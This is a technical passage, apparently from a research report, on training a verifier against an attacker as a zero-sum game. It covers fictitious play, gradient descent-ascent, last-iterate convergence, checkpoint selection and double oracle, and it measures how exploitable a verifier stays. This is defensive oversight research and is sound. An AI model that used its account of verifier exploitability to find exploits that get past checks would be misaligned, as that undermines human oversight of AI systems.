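- Some exploit or setting was never a best response in the block. Deleting it would not have changed the play, so the block is fictitious play on a smaller game. If the result already holds for smaller games and s is large enough, D grows by less than εs/2 in the block, for any small ε chosen in advance.

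Together these give D < 4as + εt/2, which is at most εt once t reaches 8as/ε. The induction starts from the game with one strategy on each side, where the gap is zero. The proof covers both simultaneous and alternating moves. Robinson remarks that the alternating version seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

The proof also bounds how fast the gap shrinks. In a game with m exploits and n settings, reducing the game to one strategy per side takes m + n − 2 deletions, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). The exponent is −1/4 for the three-exploit game.

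Robinson's theorem doesn't guarantee that the average strategies converge to a single point. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some games they can't, however the players break ties. Suppose the attacker has two exploits and the verifier has three settings. Setting 1 lets through only exploit 1, setting 2 lets through only exploit 2, and setting 3 lets through a quarter of each. The verifier's equilibrium strategy is always to use setting 3. Any attacker mixture that uses exploit 1 between 25% and 75% of the time is an equilibrium strategy.

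While the attacker's average is inside that range, the verifier stays at setting 3, which doesn't change which exploit is ahead. The attacker repeats the leading exploit until its average drifts out of the range. The verifier then responds, but by the time the attacker switches, the other exploit has built up a lead, and the average starts to drift in the opposite direction. The mixture may never stop changing, but the duality gap still goes to zero, so the gap makes a better stopping rule.

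### Outside zero-sum games

The part of training in which a helpful prover and the verifier learn together isn't zero-sum. Moon lists other classes of games in which fictitious play is known to converge, including potential games, games in which both players receive the same payoff, and, if there are no ties of certain kinds between payoffs, games in which one player has only two strategies.

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in potential games. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger) shows that the proof becomes very simple if the players take turns, as they did in Brown's own version. Suppose a player repeats one strategy until the opponent plays j, and then switches. The old strategy was a best response before j was added to the history, and the new one is a best response after, so the new strategy must do better against j. With turn-taking, j is still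 the opponent's current strategy, so each switch raises the potential. The switching must therefore stop, as it does with alternating best response. If both players switch at once, each improves against a strategy that the other has just abandoned, and the argument fails.

Fictitious play between a helpful prover and a verifier can converge to a bad equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message.

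Fictitious play may not converge at all when the players' interests are partly opposed. The first known example is a game Shapley published in 1964 (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*). Each player picks a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point if its number is one below the first player's, counting 3 as one below 1. Otherwise neither player scores.

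If both start with 1 and ties go to the lowest number, the second player's runs last 1, 5, 13 and 30 rounds. Each run after the first makes up more than half of all play so far, so the averages keep swinging. In the three-exploit game the runs also lengthen, but only by a few rounds at a time, and their share of the history shrinks. *On the convergence of fictitious play* (1998) proves more generally that, outside zero-sum games, fictitious play usually can't approach an equilibrium by cycling if both players mix more than two strategies at that equilibrium.

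### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's rate is very slow for all but small games. When each player has ten strategies, it is t^(−1/18). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. Related learning methods reach that rate, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at 1/t.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found that the speed of convergence can depend on how players break ties. In their game, each player picks one of n numbers, and the first player scores only if the numbers match. If the second player were a verifier, each of its settings would leave exactly one exploit open. The conjecture didn't specify how players break ties, so Daskalakis and Pan broke each one in the way that slowed convergence most. The gap then shrinks only as t^(−1/n).

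The construction puts a slow run of each game inside a run of the next larger one. In the three-number game, the first player repeats number 3 while the second plays 1 and 2, until the first player's three options are tied. Both players then follow a slow run of the two-number game on 1 and 2 until the second player's options are tied too. Each repetition of these stages adds the gap of a two-number run.

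This slowdown needs a tie-breaking rule that changes during play, which no one would use in practice. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) shows that breaking ties in a fixed order restores the t^(−1/2) rate for the same game. The same rate holds for any game in which only matching choices earn a payoff, whatever the size of each payoff. The proof splits play into pairs of phases. Each pair adds at most a constant to D and lasts at least D rounds. In the slowest case, after s pairs, D is proportional to s and the number of rounds t is proportional to s², so D/t falls as t^(−1/2).

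*Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) cites a second family of games with the same rate, rock-paper-scissors and its larger relatives. The three-exploit game belongs to this family, because listing its settings in the order 3, 1, 2, then doubling every entry in its table and subtracting 1, gives the usual table for rock-paper-scissors. The proof assumes that both players start with the same choice and break ties the same way. Here that means starting with exploit 1 against setting 3 and using the new order for ties. The gap then first reaches 0.1 after 40 rounds instead of 80.

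So the conjecture could still have been true whenever ties followed a fixed rule or never arose. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, ruled this out with a game in which each player has ten strategies, the only tie is in the first round, and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). Nine of the strategies form three groups, each a game of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one group for a while and then moves to the next. Play in the other groups shifts the first group's scores, so when play returns there, it proceeds as if the earlier progress had been lost.

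### A recipe for slower games

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) turned this idea into a construction that can be repeated indefinitely. For every integer k ≥ 2, they construct a game in which the gap shrinks at the rate t^(−1/k), up to constant factors, with no ties after a prescribed first move.

Both players have the same strategies and make the same choices throughout, so a single list of running totals describes the game. The largest total, called the height, never falls, and the duality gap after t rounds is twice the height divided by t. To slow convergence, the construction must make the height grow quickly relative to t.

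In rock-paper-scissors, phase q of play has one run of each strategy, and the three runs last 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds. Each phase raises the height by one. After q phases, the height is proportional to q and the number of rounds t is proportional to q², so the height grows as t^(1/2). Dividing by t gives the convergence rate t^(−1/2).

The larger game keeps rock-paper-scissors as a block and adds strategies that make play repeat old phases. Leaving aside a scaling factor, each step q goes as follows:

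1. Play runs through phases q to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes a number of rounds proportional to q² and raises the height by q.
2. One added strategy, the endpoint, becomes the best response. Its payoffs copy those of a leading strategy, with a correction that keeps its total behind that strategy's by roughly the number of phases left. It catches up as the phases run out and passes the leader only when the last one ends.
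3. Two groups of reset strategies take over. The first group lowers all the old totals and the second raises them again, until their differences match those at the start of phase q + 1. The height stays where it was.

The next step then starts from phase q + 1 instead of 2q. The game is back at an earlier position, but with a greater height. Each step takes a number of rounds proportional to q² and adds about q to the height, so after q steps the height is proportional to q² and the number of rounds, t, is proportional to q³. The ratio of height to rounds therefore falls as t^(−1/3).

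Applying the same procedure to the new game gives t^(−1/4), and so on. All the payoffs are fixed in advance. Choosing them is the hard part of the proof, because the same numbers must keep the reset strategies idle during step 1 and make them restore the right differences in step 3. Abernethy and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

A game of order k has (k + 1)² − 5 strategies for each player. The table compares its rate with Robinson's bound for a game of the same size. The number of rounds is how many it would take to reach a gap of 0.1 if the constant in front of the rate were 1.

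| k | Strategies each | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds under Robinson's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 | 10³⁸ |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100 million | 10¹⁵⁰ |

The constants depend on the game, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The three-exploit game took 80 rounds, which is close to the first row. Halving the gap again takes four times as many rounds at the t^(−1/2) rate and 256 times as many at t^(−1/8).

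For a verifier, each round means training an attacker and then retraining the verifier, so even 100 rounds is a lot. At the slower rates, training would in practice never converge. But researchers designed those games to converge slowly, and it isn't clear that attacks on real verifiers include anything like the reset strategies. Daskalakis and Pan saw rates of about t^(−1/2) in experiments with random payoffs, as did Markakis and Santorinaios, although nobody has proved that this is typical.

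### Faster variants

Lazarsfeld and colleagues study optimistic fictitious play, which counts the opponent's latest move twice. In a hardening loop, this would mean giving the newest attacker's data double weight in the pool and training the attacker against the newest verifier twice as often as against each older one. In the three-exploit game, with the same start and tie rule as before, each side has used each of its three strategies twice after six rounds, which is the equilibrium mix. The players then move away from it, and the gap after ten rounds is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for ordinary fictitious play.

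They prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, but only for games where each player has two strategies and the single equilibrium uses both, which excludes the three-exploit game. In their experiments on games with 15 strategies per player, over 10,000 rounds, the gap also seemed to shrink as 1/t, while for the ordinary version it shrank roughly as t^(−1/2). They also prove that in matching pennies, from nearly every start, the alternating version does no better than t^(−1/2), so the advantage Robinson noticed from taking turns is probably only a constant factor.

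Markakis and Santorinaios change the step size instead. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest best response a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the average. Their method tries different weights and keeps the one that makes the duality gap smallest. If the weight can be any size, the method can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one of the tied best responses after one step doesn't help, and the best weight for it is zero. They therefore require a minimum weight, δ. In random games with 50 strategies per player, their method reached a gap of 10⁻⁴ in just over 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds.

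The theory behind this method is less secure. The stated rate is 1/(κt), down to a floor that depends on δ, where κ is based on the ratio of the best response's lead over the runner-up to the size of the gap. Markakis and Santorinaios acknowledge that they can't bound κ. The proof also seems to contain a mistake. They define κ as the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of strategies, but the proof needs the smallest, because it uses κ as a lower limit. Near a tie the lead is almost zero while the gap can still be large, so the smallest value can be zero, and the guarantee would then be empty. The experiments don't depend on this guarantee.

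Fictitious play with added random noise or a penalty on extreme choices converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. These variants are close to gradient-based training.

### What a neural verifier lacks

All these theorems assume that each player finds an exact best response in every round. A training run gives no such assurance.

They also concern a fixed, finite game, and Robinson's rate depends on its size. Her theorem applies to a neural verifier in principle, but m and n are then so large that her exponent is practically zero. The faster rates depend on the structure of the payoff matrix, such as the circular pattern of rock-paper-scissors. A developer can't write down the full matrix for a neural verifier, and so can't check that it has the right structure.

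Almost-greedy fictitious play needs even more information. To choose a weight, it evaluates the duality gap at many candidate mixtures, about 50 with the search that Markakis and Santorinaios use. In a matrix game, each evaluation takes a few multiplications. For neural networks, each evaluation would require training a new attacker and a new verifier against the candidate mixture, unless the developer settles for testing only the saved ones.

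The guarantees apply to the average verifier, which requires keeping every version and drawing one at random for each case, but developers usually deploy a single network. Averaging the weights of the saved networks doesn't produce the average verifier, because a network's verdicts aren't a linear function of its weights. The newest network has trained on the whole pool of attacks, but it is only the latest best response. In the three-exploit game, that response has an exploitability of 0.5 in round 80, the same as in round 1.

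## The last checkpoint and the average in gradient-based training

In alternating best response and fictitious play, each side trains fully before it commits to a new strategy. Developers who train an attacker and a verifier together often take much smaller steps. For each side, they compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to its weights raises the attack success rate fastest. They then move the attacker's weights a little way along its gradient and the verifier's weights a little way against its own. Repeating this thousands of times is gradient descent-ascent. In a very simple game, the two sides keep chasing each other instead of settling into equilibrium, even though neither moves far in one step.

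### Four update rules on one small game

Suppose there are two exploits and two verifier settings, and each setting stops one exploit and lets the other through. The attacker uses exploit 1 with probability ½ + x, and the verifier uses the setting that misses exploit 1 with probability ½ + y. The success rate is then ½ + 2xy. Dropping the constants leaves

f(x, y) = xy,

which the attacker raises through x and the verifier lowers through y. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each side tosses a fair coin. To keep the arithmetic simple, let x and y be any numbers, not only those that give valid probabilities.

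The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both sides step at once with a step size of 0.1, the new values are

x′ = x + 0.1y and y′ = y − 0.1x.

When we square the two update equations and add them, the cross terms cancel, so x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²). The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by 1% a step, and the distance itself grows by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it increases by 37% each time.

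*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. The gradient is tangent to the circle, so a straight step along it always ends outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.01, a lap takes ten times as many steps and still ends 3% farther from the center.

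If the players take turns, the verifier responds to the attacker's new position, so y′ = y − 0.1x′. The quantity x² + y² + 0.1xy then never changes:

x′² + y′(y′ + 0.1x′) = x′² + y′y = x′(x′ − 0.1y) + y² = x² + 0.1xy + y².

Play that starts at (1, 0) stays forever on a slightly tilted ellipse, at a distance of between 0.976 and 1.026 from the equilibrium. Bailey and colleagues prove that the same kind of cycling occurs in every game of the form xᵀAy with unrestricted x and y, provided the steps aren't too large.

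*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners widely use alternation to train generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator trains against a network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Alternation prevents the explosion, but in this game the last checkpoint is no better than the first, however long training runs.

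Extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, does converge. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, then goes back and applies that gradient from the original point. On this game the result is

x′ = 0.99x + 0.1y and y′ = 0.99y − 0.1x,

which multiplies the squared distance by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. The distance falls to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps and to a tenth after 463. Each step needs two gradients. The optimistic gradient method, which Popov published in 1980, needs only one, because it moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one. It gets to the same 0.61 after 100 steps at about half the cost.

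Most neural network training uses momentum, which adds a fraction of the last move to the next one and speeds up ordinary minimization. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) prove in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* that with simultaneous steps, no amount of momentum, positive or negative, makes games like this one converge. With alternating steps, negative momentum does make them converge, because it subtracts part of the last move and damps the circling. The paper also conjectures that positive momentum makes even alternating play spiral outward. A developer who carries over optimizer settings from ordinary training could therefore turn a harmless cycle into a diverging one.

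### Low regret makes the average converge

The average of the alternating players' positions approaches equilibrium, even though the players themselves never get closer to it. Each verifier update subtracts 0.1 times the attacker's position, so over T steps the attacker's positions add up to (y₀ − y_T)/0.1 and average (y₀ − y_T)/(0.1T). Because the players stay on the ellipse, y₀ − y_T stays bounded and the average shrinks as 1/T. From a start at (1, 0), both players' averages are within 0.2 of zero after 100 steps and within 0.02 after 1,000. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size, y₀ − y_T grows exponentially, so the averages diverge too.

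The general version of this argument uses regret, the amount by which a player's total falls short of what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents. If the attacker plays the mixtures x₁, …, x_T and the verifier plays y₁, …, y_T, their regrets are

- attacker: maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ
- verifier: Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − minⱼ Σₜ (xₜᵀA)ⱼ

Add the two, and the attacks that actually got through cancel. The yₜ sum to T times their average ȳ, and the xₜ to T times x̄, so

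(attacker's regret + verifier's regret)/T = maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ (x̄ᵀA)ⱼ,

which is the duality gap of the average strategies. Freund and Schapire proved in 1999 that low regret on both sides makes the averages converge. If each regret grows no faster than √T, as standard methods guarantee against any opponent, the gap falls at least as fast as T^(−1/2).

The identity doesn't depend on how the players train, but it requires both regrets to be low. When the three-exploit loop stalls because the attacker finds only exploit 1, the verifier's regret stays low, but the attacker's grows by 1 every round because it never tries exploit 3. The developer can't compute the attacker's regret without knowing about exploit 3.

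*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that averages can converge while the strategies themselves keep cycling. In the paper's model, each player chooses the mixture that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty that discourages extreme choices. Fictitious play is the same rule without the penalty. If the penalty is based on entropy, the rule becomes multiplicative weights, in which a strategy's probability grows exponentially with its total payoff. A squared penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

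In continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small, each player's average regret is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. For multiplicative weights in the three-exploit game, that constant is log 3, so the duality gap of the averages is at most about 2.2/t.

But if some equilibrium uses every strategy, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The learning dynamics preserve volume, so a set of starting points can't shrink to a single point, and a conserved quantity keeps the runs from escaping to infinity. Poincaré's recurrence theorem then gives the result.

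In the three-exploit game, if both sides use multiplicative weights at the same speed, the conserved quantity is the product of their six probabilities. The product is largest at equilibrium, where it equals (1/3)⁶ = 1/729. From any other start it is smaller and stays constant, so play can never reach the equilibrium.

When no equilibrium uses every strategy, however, the players gradually stop using the strategies that appear in no equilibrium, and play continues among the rest. For example, when the attacker also has the fourth exploit, which succeeds 90% of the time against every setting, it gradually stops using the other three. Regularized learning therefore finds the exploit that alternating best response never used.

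The finite steps used in real training make the last checkpoint worse. Bailey and colleagues recount an earlier proof that multiplicative weights and gradient play, when both players update simultaneously, move away from such an equilibrium at any step size, even a shrinking one. With suitably shrinking steps, the regrets stay low, so the average verifier improves throughout the run while the newest verifier gets worse.

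### Methods whose last checkpoint converges

Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method converge on every zero-sum matrix game, though not always as quickly as on xy. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) proves that the duality gap of the last iterate falls as T^(−1/2). Neither method can guarantee a faster last-iterate rate across all games. The duality gap of the average iterate falls as 1/T.

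A scaled version of the small game shows where the square root comes from. For f = σxy, extragradient with step size η shrinks the distance by a factor of about exp(−η²σ²T/2) after T steps. A small σ slows convergence, but it also makes the duality gap smaller at any given distance, because the gap is proportional to σ times the distance. The worst case is σ = 1/(η√T), where the gap is proportional to 1/(η√T). Each game with a fixed σ eventually converges exponentially, but the worst-case σ gets smaller as T grows, so the worst-case gap over all these games shrinks only as 1/√T.

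The gap can also rise from one step to the next while the method converges, so an increase in exploitability between two checkpoints doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed. To prove their result, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng had to find another measure of progress that never rises. Their original proof relied on a computer search for an identity in 27 variables.

Another way to stop the cycling is to penalize each player for moving away from a fixed anchor. Take the anchor (1, 0) in the xy game and let the attacker maximize, and the verifier minimize,

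xy − 0.1(x − 1)² + 0.1y².

With the penalty, simultaneous steps of 0.1 converge, although they diverge on xy alone. The squared distance to their limit shrinks by a factor of 0.9704 a step. The limit is 0.196 from the true equilibrium, while the anchor is 1 away. Moving the anchor to the limit and training again cuts the distance to the equilibrium to about a fifth each time. A weaker penalty brings the limit closer to the equilibrium but slows convergence.

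*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the rates for such methods. With a constant penalty, the best rate over T steps is log T/T, but the developer has to choose the penalty for a particular T, and the guarantee covers only the final step. Shrinking the penalty during training gives a guarantee at every step but slows the rate to T^(−1/4). A more refined use of anchoring, which accelerates extragradient-type methods, reaches 1/T at every step, the best rate possible for a method that uses only gradients.

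These rates assume exact gradients. Gradients estimated from a batch of examples are always noisy, and the fastest last-iterate rate for noisy gradients in the same review is T^(−1/7). If the constant factor were 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 would take ten million steps.

### Best, random and last iterates

Most theory treats the quality of the last iterate, of a randomly chosen one and of the best one as much the same thing, and for the optimistic gradient method they do improve at the same rate. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, found that they can differ greatly. They studied optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoff twice and whose averages converge at the 1/T rate. In exploits and settings, one of their difficult games has these success rates:

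| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exploit 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both sides start with equal probabilities. The verifier soon favours setting 2, which lets less through overall, and the attacker moves to exploit 1, the only one that works against setting 2. Setting 1 is now better for the verifier, but only by 0.01 a round, so it takes many rounds to make up for its poor early results. During that time, exploit 1's lead over exploit 2 grows by half a point per round.

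When the verifier moves to setting 1, exploit 2 would succeed every time, but the attacker keeps using exploit 1 for a long time because of that exploit's accumulated lead. A developer watching the log would see a steady 49%.

If the difference between the settings is δ instead of 0.01, the bad stretch lasts for a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no rate for the last iterate holds across all games. A randomly chosen iterate does almost as badly, with a gap that shrinks no faster than 1/log T in the worst case. The best iterate improves at least as fast as T^(−1/6), so a run can contain good checkpoints without ending on one, although the proof covers only games with two strategies per player.

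Regret matching avoids this problem in some versions. It plays each strategy in proportion to the player's regret for not having played it more, and the poker programs Cepheus and Libratus used methods built on it. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that adds half of the latest regret as a prediction of the next. When the players take turns updating, the average converges at the rate 1/T and the best iterate at T^(−1/2). The last iterate also converges to a single equilibrium, but the paper gives no rate for it. In one of the paper's example games, the last iterate converges with alternating updates, but its duality gap stays bounded away from zero with simultaneous updates.

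In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) instead use a method that looks ahead with a large trial step and then takes a small real one. For games with a single equilibrium, they prove that it converges exponentially, with constants that depend on the game. They also prove that the method doesn't guarantee low regret, so a verifier that uses it against an attacker trained in some other way has no guarantee, even for its average.

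### Turning an average into a last iterate

Cai, Luo and colleagues found a general way to make the last iterate as good as the average. Each player privately runs an ordinary learning method but plays the average of all the strategies the method has produced so far, so the newest strategy played is that average. However, the method needs feedback on how the latest strategy it produced would have done against the latest one produced by the opponent's method, and neither player actually played these strategies.

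Because payoffs are linear in the mixtures, each player can work this out. If ūₜ lists the payoffs that a player's strategies earn against the opponent's average in round t, the payoffs against the opponent's latest suggestion are

uₜ = tūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁).

Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, the reduction gives a last-iterate rate of log d/T, where d is the number of strategies. On its own, the same method has no last-iterate rate that holds across all games. (Fasoulakis and colleagues still give T^(−1/2) as the best rate known for every zero-sum matrix game, which this result improves on.)

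For a developer who controls both sides, the reduction changes less than its convergence rate suggests, because it still requires keeping the average and it multiplies measurement errors by t. After 100 rounds, an error of one percentage point in a measured success rate becomes an error of about 100 points in the recovered rate.

Last-iterate convergence is harder when players see only outcomes, partly because of measurement error. In this setting, called bandit feedback, a player tries one strategy and learns only how that attempt went. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the last iterate then converges no faster than T^(−1/4) by one common measure, while the average can reach T^(−1/2). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers T^(−1/2) for the last iterate if each player also sees what its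 opponent did. A hardening loop usually meets that condition, since the developer can log both the attack and the verifier that judged it.

The table gives the best rates for matrix games and the number of steps the last iterate would need to reach a gap of 0.1 if the constant in front of the rate were 1.

| What each player sees | Average | Last iterate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 1/T | 1/T | 10 |
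| Exact gradients, plain extragradient or optimistic gradient | 1/T | T^(−1/2) | 100 |
| Outcome and opponent's choice | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) | 100 |
| Outcome only, in expectation | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| Outcome only, with high probability | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 |

Hait and colleagues explain why outcomes are much less informative than gradients. With only outcomes, a method has to try attacks that might beat the verifier and verifiers that might stop the attack to learn how exploitable each one is. Some of those will be bad choices, and a method with a last-iterate guarantee can't make many bad choices late in training.

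### Why the theorems don't carry over to neural networks

All these results treat a player's strategy as a list of probabilities, so the success rate of an average mixture is the average of the success rates. Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method also work with weights instead of probabilities, as long as the loss is convex in the verifier's weights and concave in the attacker's. Convexity means that the loss at the average of several weight vectors is no higher than the average of their losses, so a verifier with averaged weights does at least as well against any attack as a random draw from the saved verifiers. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

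A network with two weights can show the failure. It multiplies an input u by w₁, multiplies the result by w₂, and accepts if the answer is positive. With weights (1, 1), it accepts exactly when u is positive. With weights (−1, −1), it does the same because the minus signs cancel. Choosing one of the two at random for each case therefore gives the same verdicts, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0), a network that never accepts. Larger networks have far more of these symmetries, since reordering the hidden units changes the weights without changing any verdict.

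Weight averaging can work in simpler models. In the linear classification game, a weight that flips between +0.5 and −0.5 averages to zero, which is its equilibrium value. It may also work for networks that are close together, such as neighbouring checkpoints from one run, but regret bounds don't promise this. (Distillation and other ways of building one network from a mixture are a separate matter.)

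The last-iterate theorems also fail for losses that are neither convex nor concave. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) show that a broad class of training methods can end up, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, near a set that contains no equilibrium and not even a point where both gradients are zero. They find such sets in two-dimensional games almost identical to xy.

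It is easy to build an example. Let the attacker maximize and the verifier minimize

xy + ε(x²/2 − x⁴/4) − ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The extra terms reward each player for moving a little way from zero and penalize it for going far. For small ε, both gradients vanish only at x = y = 0, but training moves away from that point and, with small steps, settles into a loop with a radius of about 1.15. Extragradient also moves away from zero, multiplying small squared distances from it by about 1.03 a step when ε = 0.2 and the step size is 0.1.

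The last checkpoint of a neural network run may still be good. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng note that the last iterate typically performs well in GAN training, which is part of their reason for studying it. The evidence shows only that theorems about convex-concave games can't explain this performance.

### Which checkpoint to deploy

In a game where the theorems do hold, the type of guarantee determines what the developer should deploy.

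| Guarantee | What to deploy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Average iterate | All saved verifiers, with a new random draw for each case | Storing every version |
| Random iterate | One saved verifier, drawn once | Accepting that the draw may be bad |
| Best iterate | The least exploitable saved verifier | Measuring the exploitability of each one |
| Last iterate, at every step | The newest verifier | A method with this guarantee |
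| Last iterate, for a fixed T | The newest verifier, at step T only | Choosing T in advance |

If a run on the three-exploit game has saved each setting equally often, drawing one at random for each case gives the equilibrium mixture. If the setting is drawn only once and used for every case, the verifier has a single fixed setting, with an exploitability of 0.5.

A verifier may have to randomize its judgments even when the last iterate is guaranteed to converge. In the matrix-game theorems, the last iterate is itself a mixture, and in some games, such as the three-exploit game, the only equilibrium is mixed. A network with fixed weights and a fixed threshold is a single column of the matrix, so it can't play a mixed equilibrium.

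The best-iterate guarantee looks the most useful for neural networks, since developers already save checkpoints and pick among them. It ensures that a good checkpoint exists but doesn't identify it. Finding it properly requires training a new attacker against every candidate. The lowest measured exploitability will partly reflect luck in those training runs, so the selected checkpoint needs testing again with another new attacker. The cross-play matrix takes less compute and works as a first filter, because a verifier that loses badly to any saved attacker is certainly exploitable.

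None of the convergence theorems apply to neural verifiers, but the random draw over saved versions is still the best-supported option. The regret identity holds for any sequence of networks, as long as the developer averages their verdicts and not their weights. Training may not keep the regrets low, but if it does, the mixture is good. Drawing every version with equal probability is seldom the best choice, since the early verifiers are usually poor. Nguyen and colleagues note that poker solvers often improve much faster in practice when their averages emphasize later strategies. A developer who already has a cross-play matrix can compute the best probabilities from it.

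## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

A cross-play matrix is a small game, so a linear program can compute the best mixture of strategies for each side. In double oracle, each side trains against the opponent's best mixture, instead of the opponent's latest version or a plain average of its versions, and then adds the newly trained strategy to the game.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised the double oracle method for a robot that has to cross a building while avoiding an opponent's hidden sensors. The robot's strategies are paths and the opponent's are sensor placements. There are far too many paths to list, but a shortest-path algorithm can quickly find the best path against any fixed mixture of placements. A procedure like this, which returns a best response to any mixture of the opponent's strategies,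 is called a best-response oracle. The method is "double" because both sides have one.

### The algorithm and its stopping rule

Start with one exploit and one verifier setting. The restricted game is the game limited to the strategies found so far. Each round has four steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, which gives an attacker mixture x, a verifier mixture y and a value w.
2. Find the exploit that does best against y, out of all exploits in the full game. Call its success rate u.
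3. Find the setting that lets the least through against x, out of all settings in the full game. Call the rate it lets through ℓ.
4. If u − ℓ is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance, stop. Otherwise add the new exploit and the new setting to the restricted game and start the next round.

The verifier can hold every attacker to at most u by playing y, and the attacker can guarantee at least ℓ by playing x, so the value v of the full game satisfies ℓ ≤ v ≤ u. The difference u − ℓ is the duality gap of the two mixtures. Computing it with exact oracles requires no extra oracle calls, because the loop needs both best responses anyway.

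To prove that the loop ends at an equilibrium, suppose that in some round both best responses are already in the restricted game. Because y is an equilibrium strategy there, no exploit in that game succeeds against y at a rate above w, so u is at most w. Similarly, ℓ is at least w. Since v lies between ℓ and u, all four numbers are equal and the duality gap is zero. Such a round must occur, because every other round adds at least one strategy and the game is finite. With m exploits and n settings, the loop takes at most m + n − 1 rounds.

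That limit is useless for a game with billions of strategies, so the method is attractive only if most strategies never enter the restricted game. In the robot problem, most didn't. McMahan and colleagues tested seven versions with between 16 and 328 sensor placements, and the loop finished in 14 to 47 rounds. On the slowest version that they also solved directly, the linear program for the whole game took 8,713 seconds and double oracle took 18.3. The robot's oracle took at least 90% of the running time. The oracle's share would probably be higher in a hardening loop, where each oracle call is a training run.

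### Double oracle on the three-exploit game

The table traces the algorithm from exploit 1 and setting 1.

| Round | Exploits found | Settings found | Restricted value w | Verifier mixture y | Best attack on y (u) | Attacker's guarantee (ℓ) | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Setting 1 | 1 | 0 | Exploit 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | Setting 1 | 1 | 0 | Setting 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 setting 1, 2/3 setting 3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | Exploit 2 |
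| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 setting 1, 1/3 setting 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | Setting 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | Equal thirds | 1/2 | 1/2 | Nothing |

The loop reaches the exact equilibrium in five rounds. Fictitious play took 80 rounds to bring the gap down to 0.1. Fictitious play is slower because it can give an exploit more weight only by choosing it again. It chose exploit 2 five times in a row, in rounds 4 to 8, and each choice would be a separate training run. Double oracle trains exploit 2 once, and the linear program sets its weight.

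Five is also the most rounds a three-by-three game allows. The only equilibrium uses all three settings, so a method that adds one setting at a time must find all three to reach it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) make the same point about rock-paper-scissors in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

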